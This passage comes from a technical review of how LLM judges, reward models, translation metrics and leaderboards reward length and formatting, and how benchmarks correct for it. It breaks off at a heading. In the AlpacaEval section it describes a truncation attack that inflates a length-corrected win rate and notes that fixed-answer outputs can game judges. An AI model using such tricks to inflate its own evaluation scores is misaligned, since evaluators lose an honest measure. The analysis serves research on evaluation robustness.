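No judge was indifferent to length. With the basic prompt, Llama and the two Gemini models leaned toward longer answers, while GPT-4o and Claude came closer to choosing by quality. No judge chose by length alone, which would have given a padding bias of +1.00. Even Llama got 3 of the 25 truncation pairs wrong, whereas always choosing the longer answer would have got them all right.

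With only 50 pairs, the standard error of the padding bias can be as large as 0.14. The bias is clearly above zero for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro and borderline for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude's −0.12 amounts to six pairs and could easily be chance.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the unpadded original. Ten of the questions asked for creative writing, and a story probably can't nearly triple in length without gaining content. A 64-word answer may also be too brief for some questions, so a reader could reasonably prefer the longer version. The padding bias is therefore an uncertain measure of how much the judges reward empty words.

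Neither test includes pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly better. Such pairs would best separate length from quality, and *JudgmentBench* had to generate new outputs to get them.

A judge model's length bias depends on its prompt. Asking GPT-4o to reason first moved its padding bias from −0.04 to +0.26, and the combined prompt moved Claude's from −0.12 to +0.14. The combined prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%. But it made Claude more favorable to long answers, so if the human voters also favored them, some of the gain in agreement may come from a shared bias rather than better judgment.

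Soumik also tested formatting, using pairs with the same content in plain prose and in markdown with headings, bullet points and bold type. The bias toward markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. This was larger than the effect of length for every judge except Llama. Two people, one of them Soumik, compared 30 of the pairs and chose markdown only 57% of the time, while four of the judges chose it 73–97% of the time. That is too few people to establish what readers prefer. If a longer answer also adds bullet points, a preference for the formatting could easily be mistaken for a preference for length, so a padding test should keep the formatting fixed.

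### Why later studies disagree

Two studies from the summer of 2026 appear to contradict each other. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured the verbosity bias of 21 judge models and found it below 0.011 for every one. It recommends that researchers stop treating verbosity bias as a leading concern under standard pairwise prompts. A month later, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reported that bias toward padded answers is smaller in stronger judges but still present. The measured bias fell from 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, to roughly 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

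| Study | What differs in length | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soumik | Expansions by a language model, 2.8 times as long on average | Longer answer's wins minus its losses | −0.12 to +0.44 |
| Norman and colleagues | Existing pairs of answers, unedited | Correlation between length difference and verdict | Below 0.011 |
| Yang, Hou and Yang | The same padding text in every test | Verbosity bias under padding | 0.547 down to about 0.13 |

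The choice of judges explains some of the differences. Yang, Hou and Yang included much weaker models than the other two studies, and their highest figure, 0.547, comes from a judge that was right on only 46% of the pairs in LLMBar, their benchmark. LLMBar pairs a clearly better answer with one that is superficially appealing, so a weak judge can do worse than chance. Part of the 0.547 may also be due to instability, since reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of that judge's verdicts.

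The choice of judges cannot explain why Soumik's results differ from those of Norman and colleagues, because all five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested. Llama 3.3 70B had a padding bias of +0.44 in Soumik's test but a correlation of only 0.0011 in the other study. Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favored shorter answers in Soumik's test, had a higher correlation than Llama, at 0.0035. Hosting companies sometimes update models without notice, but an update is unlikely to have removed such a large bias from several models at once.

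Prompts may account for some of the gap. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt, suppressed built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and warn that their finding may not hold for other rubrics. Soumik's results show that asking for reasoning can increase the preference for length, but even Soumik's basic prompt, which required only a verdict and brief reasons, produced +0.40 and +0.44.

That leaves the measure and the size of the manipulation. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length with the verdict across 2,391 existing pairs from MT-Bench, without editing any answers. The answers in ordinary pairs may differ only a little in length, and they also differ in accuracy, style and completeness, any of which can outweigh length. A judge could therefore show almost no correlation on such pairs and still choose a padded answer when the two answers differ only in length.

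Even so, these correlations are suspiciously small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce correlations of about 0.02 in either direction, yet those for all 21 judges fell between 0.0004 and 0.0103. The judges also agreed with the human votes on 79–85% of the pairs without ties. If those votes favor longer answers, the judges' verdicts should correlate noticeably with length too.

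The correlations are smaller than chance should produce, which may be due to how they were calculated. The judges saw each pair in both orders. If the calculation reversed the verdicts for the swapped copies but not the length differences, any preference for length would cancel out and leave values very close to zero. This conjecture could be tested by running the same calculation on a rule that always picks the longer answer, since a correct calculation should then give a large correlation.

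Padding experiments are better evidence on whether length alone changes a verdict, and they suggest that it still does for many judges. Yang, Hou and Yang padded every answer with the same generic, innocuous text, which avoids the uneven quality of Soumik's expansions. But a repeated generic passage is easy to recognize as irrelevant, so their 0.13 may understate the effect of wordiness that looks like useful detail. Their claim about stronger judges rests on an association across eight models from two families. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a larger padding bias than the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash, although 50 pairs are too few to be sure of the order.

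Judges that handle images as well as text have the same problem. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that making an answer wordier without changing its content affects their judgments more than changing the order of the answers.

### Rewriting twice to test reward models

A length bias matters more in a reward model than in a judge that only grades finished systems, because developers train language models to raise the reward model's scores. A naive estimate of this bias, the average reward for long answers minus the average for short ones, can be confounded because the long answers may also be more accurate or have fewer typos.

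When a model rewrites each answer to a new length, it also tidies the text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever property they had asked it to change. If a short, sloppy answer becomes a long, tidy one and its reward rises, the rise could come from the length or the tidiness.

RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, removes this side effect with a further rewrite. For an answer that starts short, the procedure has four steps:

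1. Ask a language model to make the answer longer and change nothing else.
2. Ask it to make the longer version shorter again, and change nothing else.
3. Score both rewrites with the reward model and discard the original.
4. Subtract the reward of the short rewrite from the reward of the long one.

Both texts in the comparison have now passed through the rewriting model, so both are tidy, and the tidiness cancels out. For an answer that starts long, the procedure runs the other way, shortening it first and then lengthening it. If R is the reward, long(y) is a rewrite of answer y to be longer and short(y) a rewrite to be shorter, the difference for each answer is

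- R(long(y)) − R(short(long(y))) if y starts short
- R(long(short(y))) − R(short(y)) if y starts long

The estimated effect of length is the average of these differences over all the answers.

One of the researchers' examples is an answer about the controls of first-person shooter games, which begins its sentences without capital letters. The original answer got a reward of 0.117, a longer rewrite got 0.155, and a shortened version of that rewrite got 0.147. Length appears to add 0.038 when the longer rewrite is compared with the original, but only 0.007 when it is compared with the shortened version. Most of the gain remained after the text was shortened again, so length could not have caused that part of it.

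Reber and colleagues print eight randomly chosen examples of this kind. The average effect of length is 0.019 with one rewrite and 0.002 with two, and the second rewrite reverses the sign in three of the eight. Eight examples are too few to establish the size of a reward model's bias, but they show how much of an apparent length effect can come from the rewriting.

To test RATE on a case with a known answer, the researchers added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. They then estimated how much beginning with a vowel changed the reward, an effect that should be close to zero. The naive and single-rewrite estimates both showed a penalty for vowels that grew with the number of typos, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In one example, a review full of typos had a reward of −7.6, its rewrite −5.6, and the rewrite of that rewrite −5.6. Comparing the review with its rewrite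 gives a vowel penalty of 2.0 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives zero.

They also tested length directly, replacing the reward model with a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Length should hardly affect such a classifier. When the researchers selected reviews so that long ones were more often positive, the naive estimate rose as that link grew stronger. The RATE estimate again stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below it.

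For several leading reward models, the naive estimate of the length effect was much larger than RATE's. Reber and colleagues conclude that the reported length bias of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. They also looked at a reward model designed to correct several biases in an earlier model, including length bias. By RATE's measure, it improved less on length than it first appeared, probably because the earlier model had less length bias to remove.

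RATE gives a correct average if the unintended changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effect of length. The second assumption would fail if a reward model penalized typos more in long answers than in short ones.

For length, the assumption about direction is the more doubtful one. Models often add explanations or examples when they lengthen an answer, but not when they shorten one. When GPT-4o lengthened a terse list of the advantages of solid-state drives, it turned the items into explanations. RATE cannot cancel a change that occurs only when an answer is lengthened, so its estimate includes the value of any added content. This error would usually make the length effect look too large, which strengthens the finding that it is small. The researchers acknowledge that judging the quality of the rewrites is subjective and that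 the wording of the instruction partly defines what the experiment measures.

### Translation metrics that penalize length

Automatic judges can also be biased against longer text. In machine translation, developers filter training data and choose between candidate translations using metrics that don't need a human reference translation. Many of these metrics imitate a human rating scheme in which annotators mark errors and add up the penalties. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested both trained metrics and judge models instructed to list a translation's errors. The tests covered translations between English and ten other languages (German, Chinese, Spanish, French, Japanese, Korean, Hindi, Arabic, Russian and Portuguese).

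They first lengthened passages by adding correct text. They took the first five segments of each document, in versions that professional translators had carefully revised. Each segment was one or two sentences long. They scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to five. If every segment is free of errors, the score should stay the same, but in all ten languages, every metric scored the five-segment passage lower on average than the first segment alone.

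The second manipulation changed the wording of each translation but kept the content fixed. A language model wrote five paraphrases of each translation, and an automatic metric with access to a reference selected two of similar quality. Two professional bilingual annotators for each language then compared the two paraphrases without being told which was shorter. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair only if both annotators judged the two equally good, which left 1,759 of 1,851 pairs. A metric without a length bias should prefer the shorter version 50% of the time.

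The table shows the range of score drops across the ten languages, on a scale of 0 to 100, and how often each metric preferred the shorter paraphrase. A dash means the researchers did not use the metric in that experiment.

| Metric | Drop from one segment to five | Shorter preferred, from English | Shorter preferred, into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE (trained) | 4.0–8.0 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
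| CometKiwi (trained) | 1.5–5.6 | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL (trained) | – | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 2.5–9.3 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (judge) | 5.4–13.5 | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.0, fine-tuned (judge) | 1.7–5.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (judge) | 1.8–8.6 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | – | 40.6% | 42.2% |

On this scale, a minor error lowers the score by 4 points and a major one by 20, so adding four correct segments often lowered the score as much as one or two minor errors would. Some of the decline may be deserved, because even professional translations contain small errors and a longer passage is likely to contain more of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that the drops are too large to be explained this way. Their argument is convincing for Qwen3-8B's drop of 13.5 points but less so for CometKiwi's drop of 1.5.

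The paraphrases avoid that objection because each pair translates the same source and the annotators found the two versions equal. They also show that a metric can penalize added content without penalizing wordiness. Qwen3-8B had the largest drops as passages grew but almost no preference between short and long paraphrases. However, this near-neutral result covers only the 940 pairs for which the researchers could read its output, and they lost more long texts than short ones.

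Some languages show larger effects than the average over all ten. CometKiwi scored the shorter version higher in 75.7% of pairs translated from Japanese into English, but in only 41.8% of those from English into German. For Japanese into English, the share rose from 61% when the versions differed by at most 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 100% when they differed by more than 60, although the last group had only ten pairs.

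In the translation test, Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the longer paraphrase in nearly 60% of cases. It also leaned toward longer answers in Soumik's padding test, so the two results support each other across different tasks. The translation result is more striking in that the length differences were mostly small. About 60% of the pairs differed by no more than 20 tokens, in texts of at least about 200 tokens, while Soumik's expansions nearly tripled the length.

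Zhang and colleagues traced MetricX-24's penalty on longer passages to its training data, which had few long examples without errors. The metric could therefore learn to treat length itself as a sign of errors. A larger model did not solve the problem. In translation from English, the average preference for the shorter paraphrase rose slightly across three increasing model sizes, from 51.6% to 54.7%.

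Their proposed fix is to train the metric to predict the error score per token instead of the total. During training, they divide each human error score by the length of the translation, so a score of 4 in a 200-token translation becomes 0.02 per token. When the metric scores a new translation, they multiply its prediction by the length to recover a total. An error-free translation has a score of zero per token at any length, so the shortage of long, perfect examples should matter less.

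The new version gave a smaller penalty than the original to passages of more than three segments. Its agreement with human ratings stayed within 1.5 percentage points of the original's on standard tests. The researchers tested it only on growing passages, so it is not yet known whether it would also remove the preference for the shorter of two equally good translations.

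## How do leaderboards correct for length, and how well does it work?

Zhang and colleagues reduced a length bias by retraining the metric. Leaderboard operators usually can't do that, because their scores come from a commercial judge model or a crowd of voters. Instead, they estimate how much of each score came from length and subtract it. The adjusted score is only as good as that estimate, and leaderboards have obtained it in quite different ways.

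### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark for chat systems. A system answers 805 instructions, and a judge model built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the system's answer.

Its designers at first left length uncorrected, because people had shown a similar preference in the data they analyzed. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it turned out that developers could exploit the judge's preference much further than they could probably have exploited a human one. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore asked what a system's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

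P(system preferred) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. The three terms are

- the model term, which is the system's general advantage or disadvantage against the baseline;
- the length term, φ × tanh(d / s), where d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect;
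- the instruction term, which allows for the baseline being harder to beat on some instructions than on others.

The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. A length difference of one standard deviation gives 0.76, two give 0.96, and three give 0.995.

To correct the win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms, and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions. Suppose a system has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 0.8. On an average instruction, where the instruction term is zero, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the three terms sum to 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance falls to 40%, so the system's slight advantage over the baseline came only from its longer answer.

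The corrected figure can still be read as a win rate, because a system gets exactly 50% against itself, and if A gets 40% against B, B gets 60% against A. Dividing the win rate by length would usually break both rules. The researchers estimate the difficulty of the instructions once and then fit each system separately, so adding a system doesn't change earlier scores.

To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues ran each system with the standard prompt, a prompt asking for answers as concise as possible while still complete, and a prompt asking for as much detail as possible. The table compares the concise and detailed prompts, with the gaps in percentage points.

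| System | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Raw gap | Corrected: concise | Corrected: detailed | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% | 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
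| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% | 22.0% | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 2.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw score ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on one sentence in the prompt, while its length-corrected score ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. For Mixtral, the correction almost eliminated the prompt's effect.

The gap between the concise and detailed prompts changed much less for the other systems. It narrowed from 13.8 points to 12.2 for the older GPT-4 and widened from 5.4 points to 6.2 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers' summary measure, a normalized standard deviation, fell from about 25% to 10%, but some of that decrease seems to come from higher scores rather than steadier ones. The correction raised the scores of systems that wrote less than the baseline, so a gap of the same size became smaller relative to the scores. Even a perfect correction might not remove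 the whole gap, because a prompt that asks for more detail can produce a more useful answer, which the judge should reward.

### Agreement with human voters

Dubois and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval's ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers. Correcting for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 systems. The improvement is suggestive but not certain (p = 0.07). It also doesn't show that the corrected score is free of length bias, because Arena's voters favor long answers too. A score that ignored length completely might agree with them less.

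Removing the length effect brought the judge closer to voters who also like length, possibly because the judge had favored length more than they did, or because developers had tuned their systems to that judge. The rank changes fit both explanations. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A version of Mistral further trained by the AI company Snorkel wrote longer answers than the baseline and fell eight places. Proprietary systems generally gained, and the biggest losses were among open models trained on human preferences.

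### Deliberate truncation

A length correction that raises the scores of short answers creates a new way to cheat. Researchers took GPT-4's answers and cut each one to a few characters unless it was much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7%.

The system wins when its answers are as long as the baseline's and loses when they are short, so the regression attributes the pattern to a very large length effect and predicts that the system would do very well at equal length. Without a safeguard against this, the correction gave the truncated set 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues then added regularization, a small penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and uses length only for what remains. This lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

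In practice, leaving the answers alone would have worked better than the attack, because the ordinary GPT-4 entries on the leaderboard had corrected scores between 30.2% and 38.1%. But the experiment shows that the correction can give a system credit for answers it never wrote. A system that gives one fixed answer to every instruction can inflate its score far more, and length control does not prevent this.

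Two simpler corrections existed at the time. One divided the win rate by a function of the average length difference. The other was banding with two bands, which averaged the win rate for answers longer than the baseline's and the win rate for shorter answers.

| Method | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three prompts | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 |
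| Regression | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Division by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of two length bands | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Banding failed badly against truncation because it only works when each band contains enough answers. After truncation, hardly any answers are longer than the baseline's, and those few, which are good, count for half the score. Division did surprisingly well, but the researchers preferred the regression, mainly because it estimates a defined quantity and produces a proper win rate.

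The formula implies that the regression also corrects poorly for length when a system's answers are always much longer or shorter than the baseline's. The regression estimates φ from how a system's results vary with length across instructions. If a system always writes about three standard deviations more than the baseline, tanh(d / s) is close to 1 for every answer. The length term is then almost constant, and the regression can't distinguish it from the model term. Because the regularization favors the model term, most of the reward for length would stay in the score. A system that is always much shorter would likewise keep most of its length penalty, which may partly explain why some systems remained sensitive to the prompt.

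### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena collects votes between the answers of two anonymous models and turns them into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a strength β and assumes that

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B)

In the summer of 2024, some of the results puzzled people. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked above much larger ones, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an analysis by the group behind the site, tested whether length and formatting were responsible. It added four style features to the regression:

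P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z is a difference between the two answers in length, lists, headers or bold text, and each γ is the strength of that feature's effect. The leaderboard ranks the models by β alone.

The length difference is relative to the total length of both answers:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

LMSYS divided the difference in length by the combined length. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens therefore differ by 20 / 1,020, or 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 20 / 60, or 0.33. This makes sense because a reader is much more likely to notice 20 extra tokens in the shorter pair. It then normalized the features so that their coefficients could be compared.

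| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length had by far the largest effect. If normalizing here means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer that is one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival wins about 56% of the time. The same advantage in bold text gives only 50.5%. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is in the regression, so most of the apparent preference for lists was a preference for the long answers that contain them. In Soumik's experiment, by contrast, four of the five judge models responded more strongly to formatting than to length, so human voters and judge models may need different corrections.

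When the regression included all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while controlling for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Its plain formatting therefore seems to have lost it votes, although the estimated effect of formatting includes some of the effect of length when the regression has no length term.

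Unlike the AlpacaEval correction, style control uses the same coefficients for all models. A single entrant has little influence on a coefficient fitted to everyone's votes, so deliberate truncation should be much less effective. But a shared coefficient assumes that extra words help every model equally. If one model's extra words are careful explanations and another's are filler, the correction penalizes both equally.

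The main weakness, which LMSYS acknowledges, is that the analysis is observational. On a reasoning question, for example, an answer that works through the steps will be both longer and more likely to be right, so the regression would attribute some of the benefit of the reasoning to length. The rank changes show that the correction affects the ranking, but not that it makes the ranking better. A useful test would be to enter one model twice, with one prompt asking for short answers and the other for long answers with the same content, and see whether both entries get the same β. LMSYS said that it hoped to run randomized trials of length and formatting.

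### Adding tone and emojis

A later analysis by Arena, as the site is now called, extended the method to emojis and tone. A judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into one of five classes from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. After the correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

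Tone is harder to treat as a surface feature than length is. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time and beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that this is because some visitors ask the chatbot to make fun of them. An insulting answer is correct in that case, and a regression that subtracts the effect of tone also subtracts credit for following the request. As with length, the analysis can't rule out that better answers tend to be more positive.

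LMSYS planned to extend style control to all of the leaderboard's categories, and Arena announced the same for the version with tone and emojis.

### A fixed penalty in HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in 2026, scores replies to 525 conversations with clinicians. Each conversation has its own rubric, which can also deduct points for errors. A longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion, so length can raise the score even when the judge model marks every criterion correctly.

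The correction is a fixed price per character:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

The coefficient c is 0.0000294 per character on a 0-to-1 scale, or 1.47 points per 500 characters on a 0-to-100 scale. A reply of 4,400 characters is 2,400 over the limit and loses 7.1 points. A reply of 2,000 characters loses nothing, and a shorter one gains points.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for two updated chat models, describes how the company obtained such penalties by running several of its own models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much their scores rose with length. This is closer to an experiment than the two leaderboard regressions, because the researchers changed the length themselves. It is also practical, because anyone can do the calculation and new entrants don't change c.

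But a verbosity setting changes content as well as length, so c also includes points that a model deserved, such as those for adding a relevant warning. OpenAI deducts them anyway because, it says, unnecessarily long replies are less useful to patients and clinicians. Whether to remove the deserved points depends on whether length is a confounder or a mediator in the comparison.

The effect of length on scores varies widely between benchmarks, so a penalty measured on one can't be assumed to fit another. For every 500 extra characters, OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional, 2.99 on the original HealthBench, 3.92 on HealthBench Hard, a harder subset, and only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus. Scores on HealthBench Consensus are already around 95, which leaves little room for length to raise them.

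OpenAI publishes raw scores and average lengths alongside the adjusted scores, so readers can see how much the correction changes the scores. The table covers two of the benchmarks.

| Model | HealthBench: raw | Characters | Adjusted | HealthBench Professional: raw | Characters | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 50.9 | 1,922 | 51.4 | 40.7 | 2,775 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 1,514 | 55.0 | 56.6 | 2,894 | 54.0 |
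| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.7 | 1,567 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 2,920 | 44.1 |

Correcting for length hardly changes GPT-5.6 Sol's lead over GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Professional, which is 15.9 points before the correction and 15.6 after. On HealthBench, the correction raises Sol's lead from 1.2 points to 3.6, so two thirds of the adjusted lead comes from shorter replies. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the correction changes the conclusion. The system card describes Luna as better than GPT-5.5 Instant on every evaluation, but Luna's raw HealthBench score is 0.2 points lower.

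The bonus for short replies also gives odd results when replies are extremely short. Under the HealthBench Hard penalty, an empty reply that earned no points and triggered no deductions would score 15.7, not far below the adjusted 20.2 of GPT-5.3 Instant, an earlier OpenAI model. A linear penalty can't be accurate at every length from an empty reply to a long essay, and the verbosity settings presumably covered only the middle of that range.

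The effect of a length penalty also depends on whether scores are limited before or after averaging. *InclusionMed* (2026), an evaluation of medical AI by outside researchers, applies the penalty to each of 4,200 grades per model, averages them, and limits only the final average to the reporting range. A useless reply of 4,400 characters therefore counts as −7.1 in the average. If the researchers had instead set negative grades to 0 before averaging, a useless reply would have counted as 0 at any length.

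### A slope from two models applied to ten

The approach has spread to benchmarks with fewer models to calibrate it. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested ten systems on clinical questions in Chinese, 1,217 of them open-ended. They divided these into standardized scenarios, which give the question and the necessary facts, and real-world scenarios, which give a complete laboratory report without identifying the problem.

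To estimate the effect of length, they gave about a third of the open-ended questions to two of the ten systems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, and prompted each for a concise, an ordinary and a detailed interpretation. For each system and type of scenario, they fitted a line to the average scores for the three prompts. The slopes in the table are in points per 1,000 characters, with scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

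| Scenarios | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Standardized | 7.9 (95% interval 5.6–10.4) | 4.2 (2.4–6.0) |
| Real-world | 5.2 (3.3–7.1) | 5.7 (3.3–8.3) |

Zhao and colleagues averaged the four slopes and applied the result, 5.75 points per 1,000 characters, to all ten systems. They did not adjust replies of median length, which was 1,151 characters for standardized scenarios and 1,730 for real-world ones. The penalty per character is about twice that of HealthBench Professional, but the two are not comparable because a Chinese character carries much more information than a letter of the alphabet.

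On the standardized scenarios, DeepSeek's slope is almost twice Qwen's, though both answered the same questions. The other eight systems may differ too, but nobody measured their slopes. Adjusting every score by the average slope would take too many points from a system that gains little from its extra words and too few from one that gains a lot. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the adjusted scores a sensitivity analysis and saying that the adjustment does not remove the influence of length.

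The adjustment works reasonably well as a sensitivity analysis. The ranking on real-world scenarios stayed the same, and on standardized scenarios the rank correlation between the raw and adjusted scores was 0.93. The most visible change on the standardized scenarios was in second place, where Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro fell from 45.3 to 40.7 and Kimi-K3 rose from 44.2 to 45.6. The published scores imply that Doubao's replies were about 1,000 characters longer on average, so any shared slope above roughly 1.1 points per 1,000 characters would reverse the order. All four estimates are well above that, so the order reverses whichever is used. This result still assumes that Doubao and Kimi gain from length at about the same rate.

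The length penalty in *InclusionMed* can push a single reply's score below zero, but Zhao and colleagues don't allow this. They also give a reply no points if it contains a safety-critical error, however short the reply is.

### A system built around the penalty

Once a length penalty is public, developers can adjust the length of their answers to suit it. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe a clinical system with several components built on Google's Gemini models. They cite the HealthBench Professional length penalty as a reason for shortening the system's replies.

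The system's replies of 4,000–5,000 characters had the highest average rubric score, 71, followed by those of 2,000–3,000 characters, with 68. Replies under 2,000 characters averaged only 47, probably in part because they left out things the rubric required. If these are scores before the length penalty, the penalty reverses the order of the top two ranges, since a reply of 4,500 characters ends up with about 64 points and one of 2,500 characters with about 67.

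The next version of MDIA had a 3,000-character limit on the main text, along with instructions to cut filler but never clinical content. Average length fell from 4,383 characters to 2,789. With GPT-5.4 as the judge model, the score rose from 61.7 to 62.7, a gain smaller than the standard error of about 2.3 points.

Cutting 1,594 characters reduced the penalty by 4.7 points. The adjusted score rose by only 1.1, so the rubric score before adjustment must have fallen by about 3.6. For every 1,000 characters cut, the system lost about 2.3 rubric points and regained 2.9 through the smaller penalty. Evidently, either the system cut more than filler despite its instructions, or the judge model gave credit for filler. A second judge model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also scored the shorter replies lower, at 65.9 against 67.7 for the longer ones. A footnote in the paper reverses these two figures, but the abstract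 and tables both give 65.9 for the shorter replies.

OpenAI introduced the penalty to discourage long replies, and MDIA's developers legitimately responded by writing shorter ones, which busy clinicians may well prefer. But this changes what the adjusted score means. The score estimates how good a system's replies would be at a standard length if its developers ignored length, but for MDIA it also measures how well the developers balanced lost rubric points against the penalty. With a different value of c, they would have had reason to choose a different length. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report a lead of 3.7 points over OpenAI's own system for clinicians, and about 1.1 points of that lead came with the version that shortened the replies.

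### Publishing length beside the score

In the Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark, a judge model scores answers to difficult prompts and creative writing tasks. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a way of keeping answers short during training. The paper follows the benchmark's official procedure, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and reports the average length next to each score. It doesn't state whether the scores are corrected for length.

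Even without a correction, reporting scores and average output lengths together can rule out length as the explanation for a gain. Weng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to maximize a reward model's score. Its creative writing score rose from 16.5 to 48.2, but its average output also grew from 2,004 tokens to 2,638, so length could explain some of the gain. They also trained a version with a bonus for brevity, given only to answers that were already better than average. That version scored 50.5 with an average of 1,723 tokens, fewer than the untrained model.

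The figures include the tokens a model produces while reasoning before its answer. The judge's preference for length would normally apply to the answer itself, and a model could reason less while writing longer answers, so settling the question would require the length of the answers alone.

The comparison also does not show whether the reward model and the judge both give higher scores for some other feature of the text. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the model's score fell from 29.2 to 26.9 after ordinary training and to 26.0 with the brevity bonus. The large gain in creative writing was therefore not part of a general improvement, and a length correction could not have shown this.

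## What score does an output get if it ignores the task?

Correcting for length leaves any other influences on a score in place. A broader test, called a negative control, removes something that a good score should require, such as the question, and scores what is left. The experimenter doesn't need to estimate how much length matters, because they know beforehand roughly what the score should be. The table lists five negative controls.

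| Control | Expected result | What a higher score proves |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer to every prompt | No wins, or the lowest grade | Text can earn credit without responding to the prompt |
| An answer paired with the wrong question | Far below the score with the right question | That much of the normal score does not come from answering the question |
| A metric or classifier that sees only part of the input | Chance, or whatever the visible part can fairly support | The labels or the ranking method reward something other than the intended comparison |
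| An agent that does nothing | Zero | The success check accepts inaction |
| An explanation of a different case | No better than no explanation | The benefit comes from the presence of text, not from what it says |

### Partial inputs

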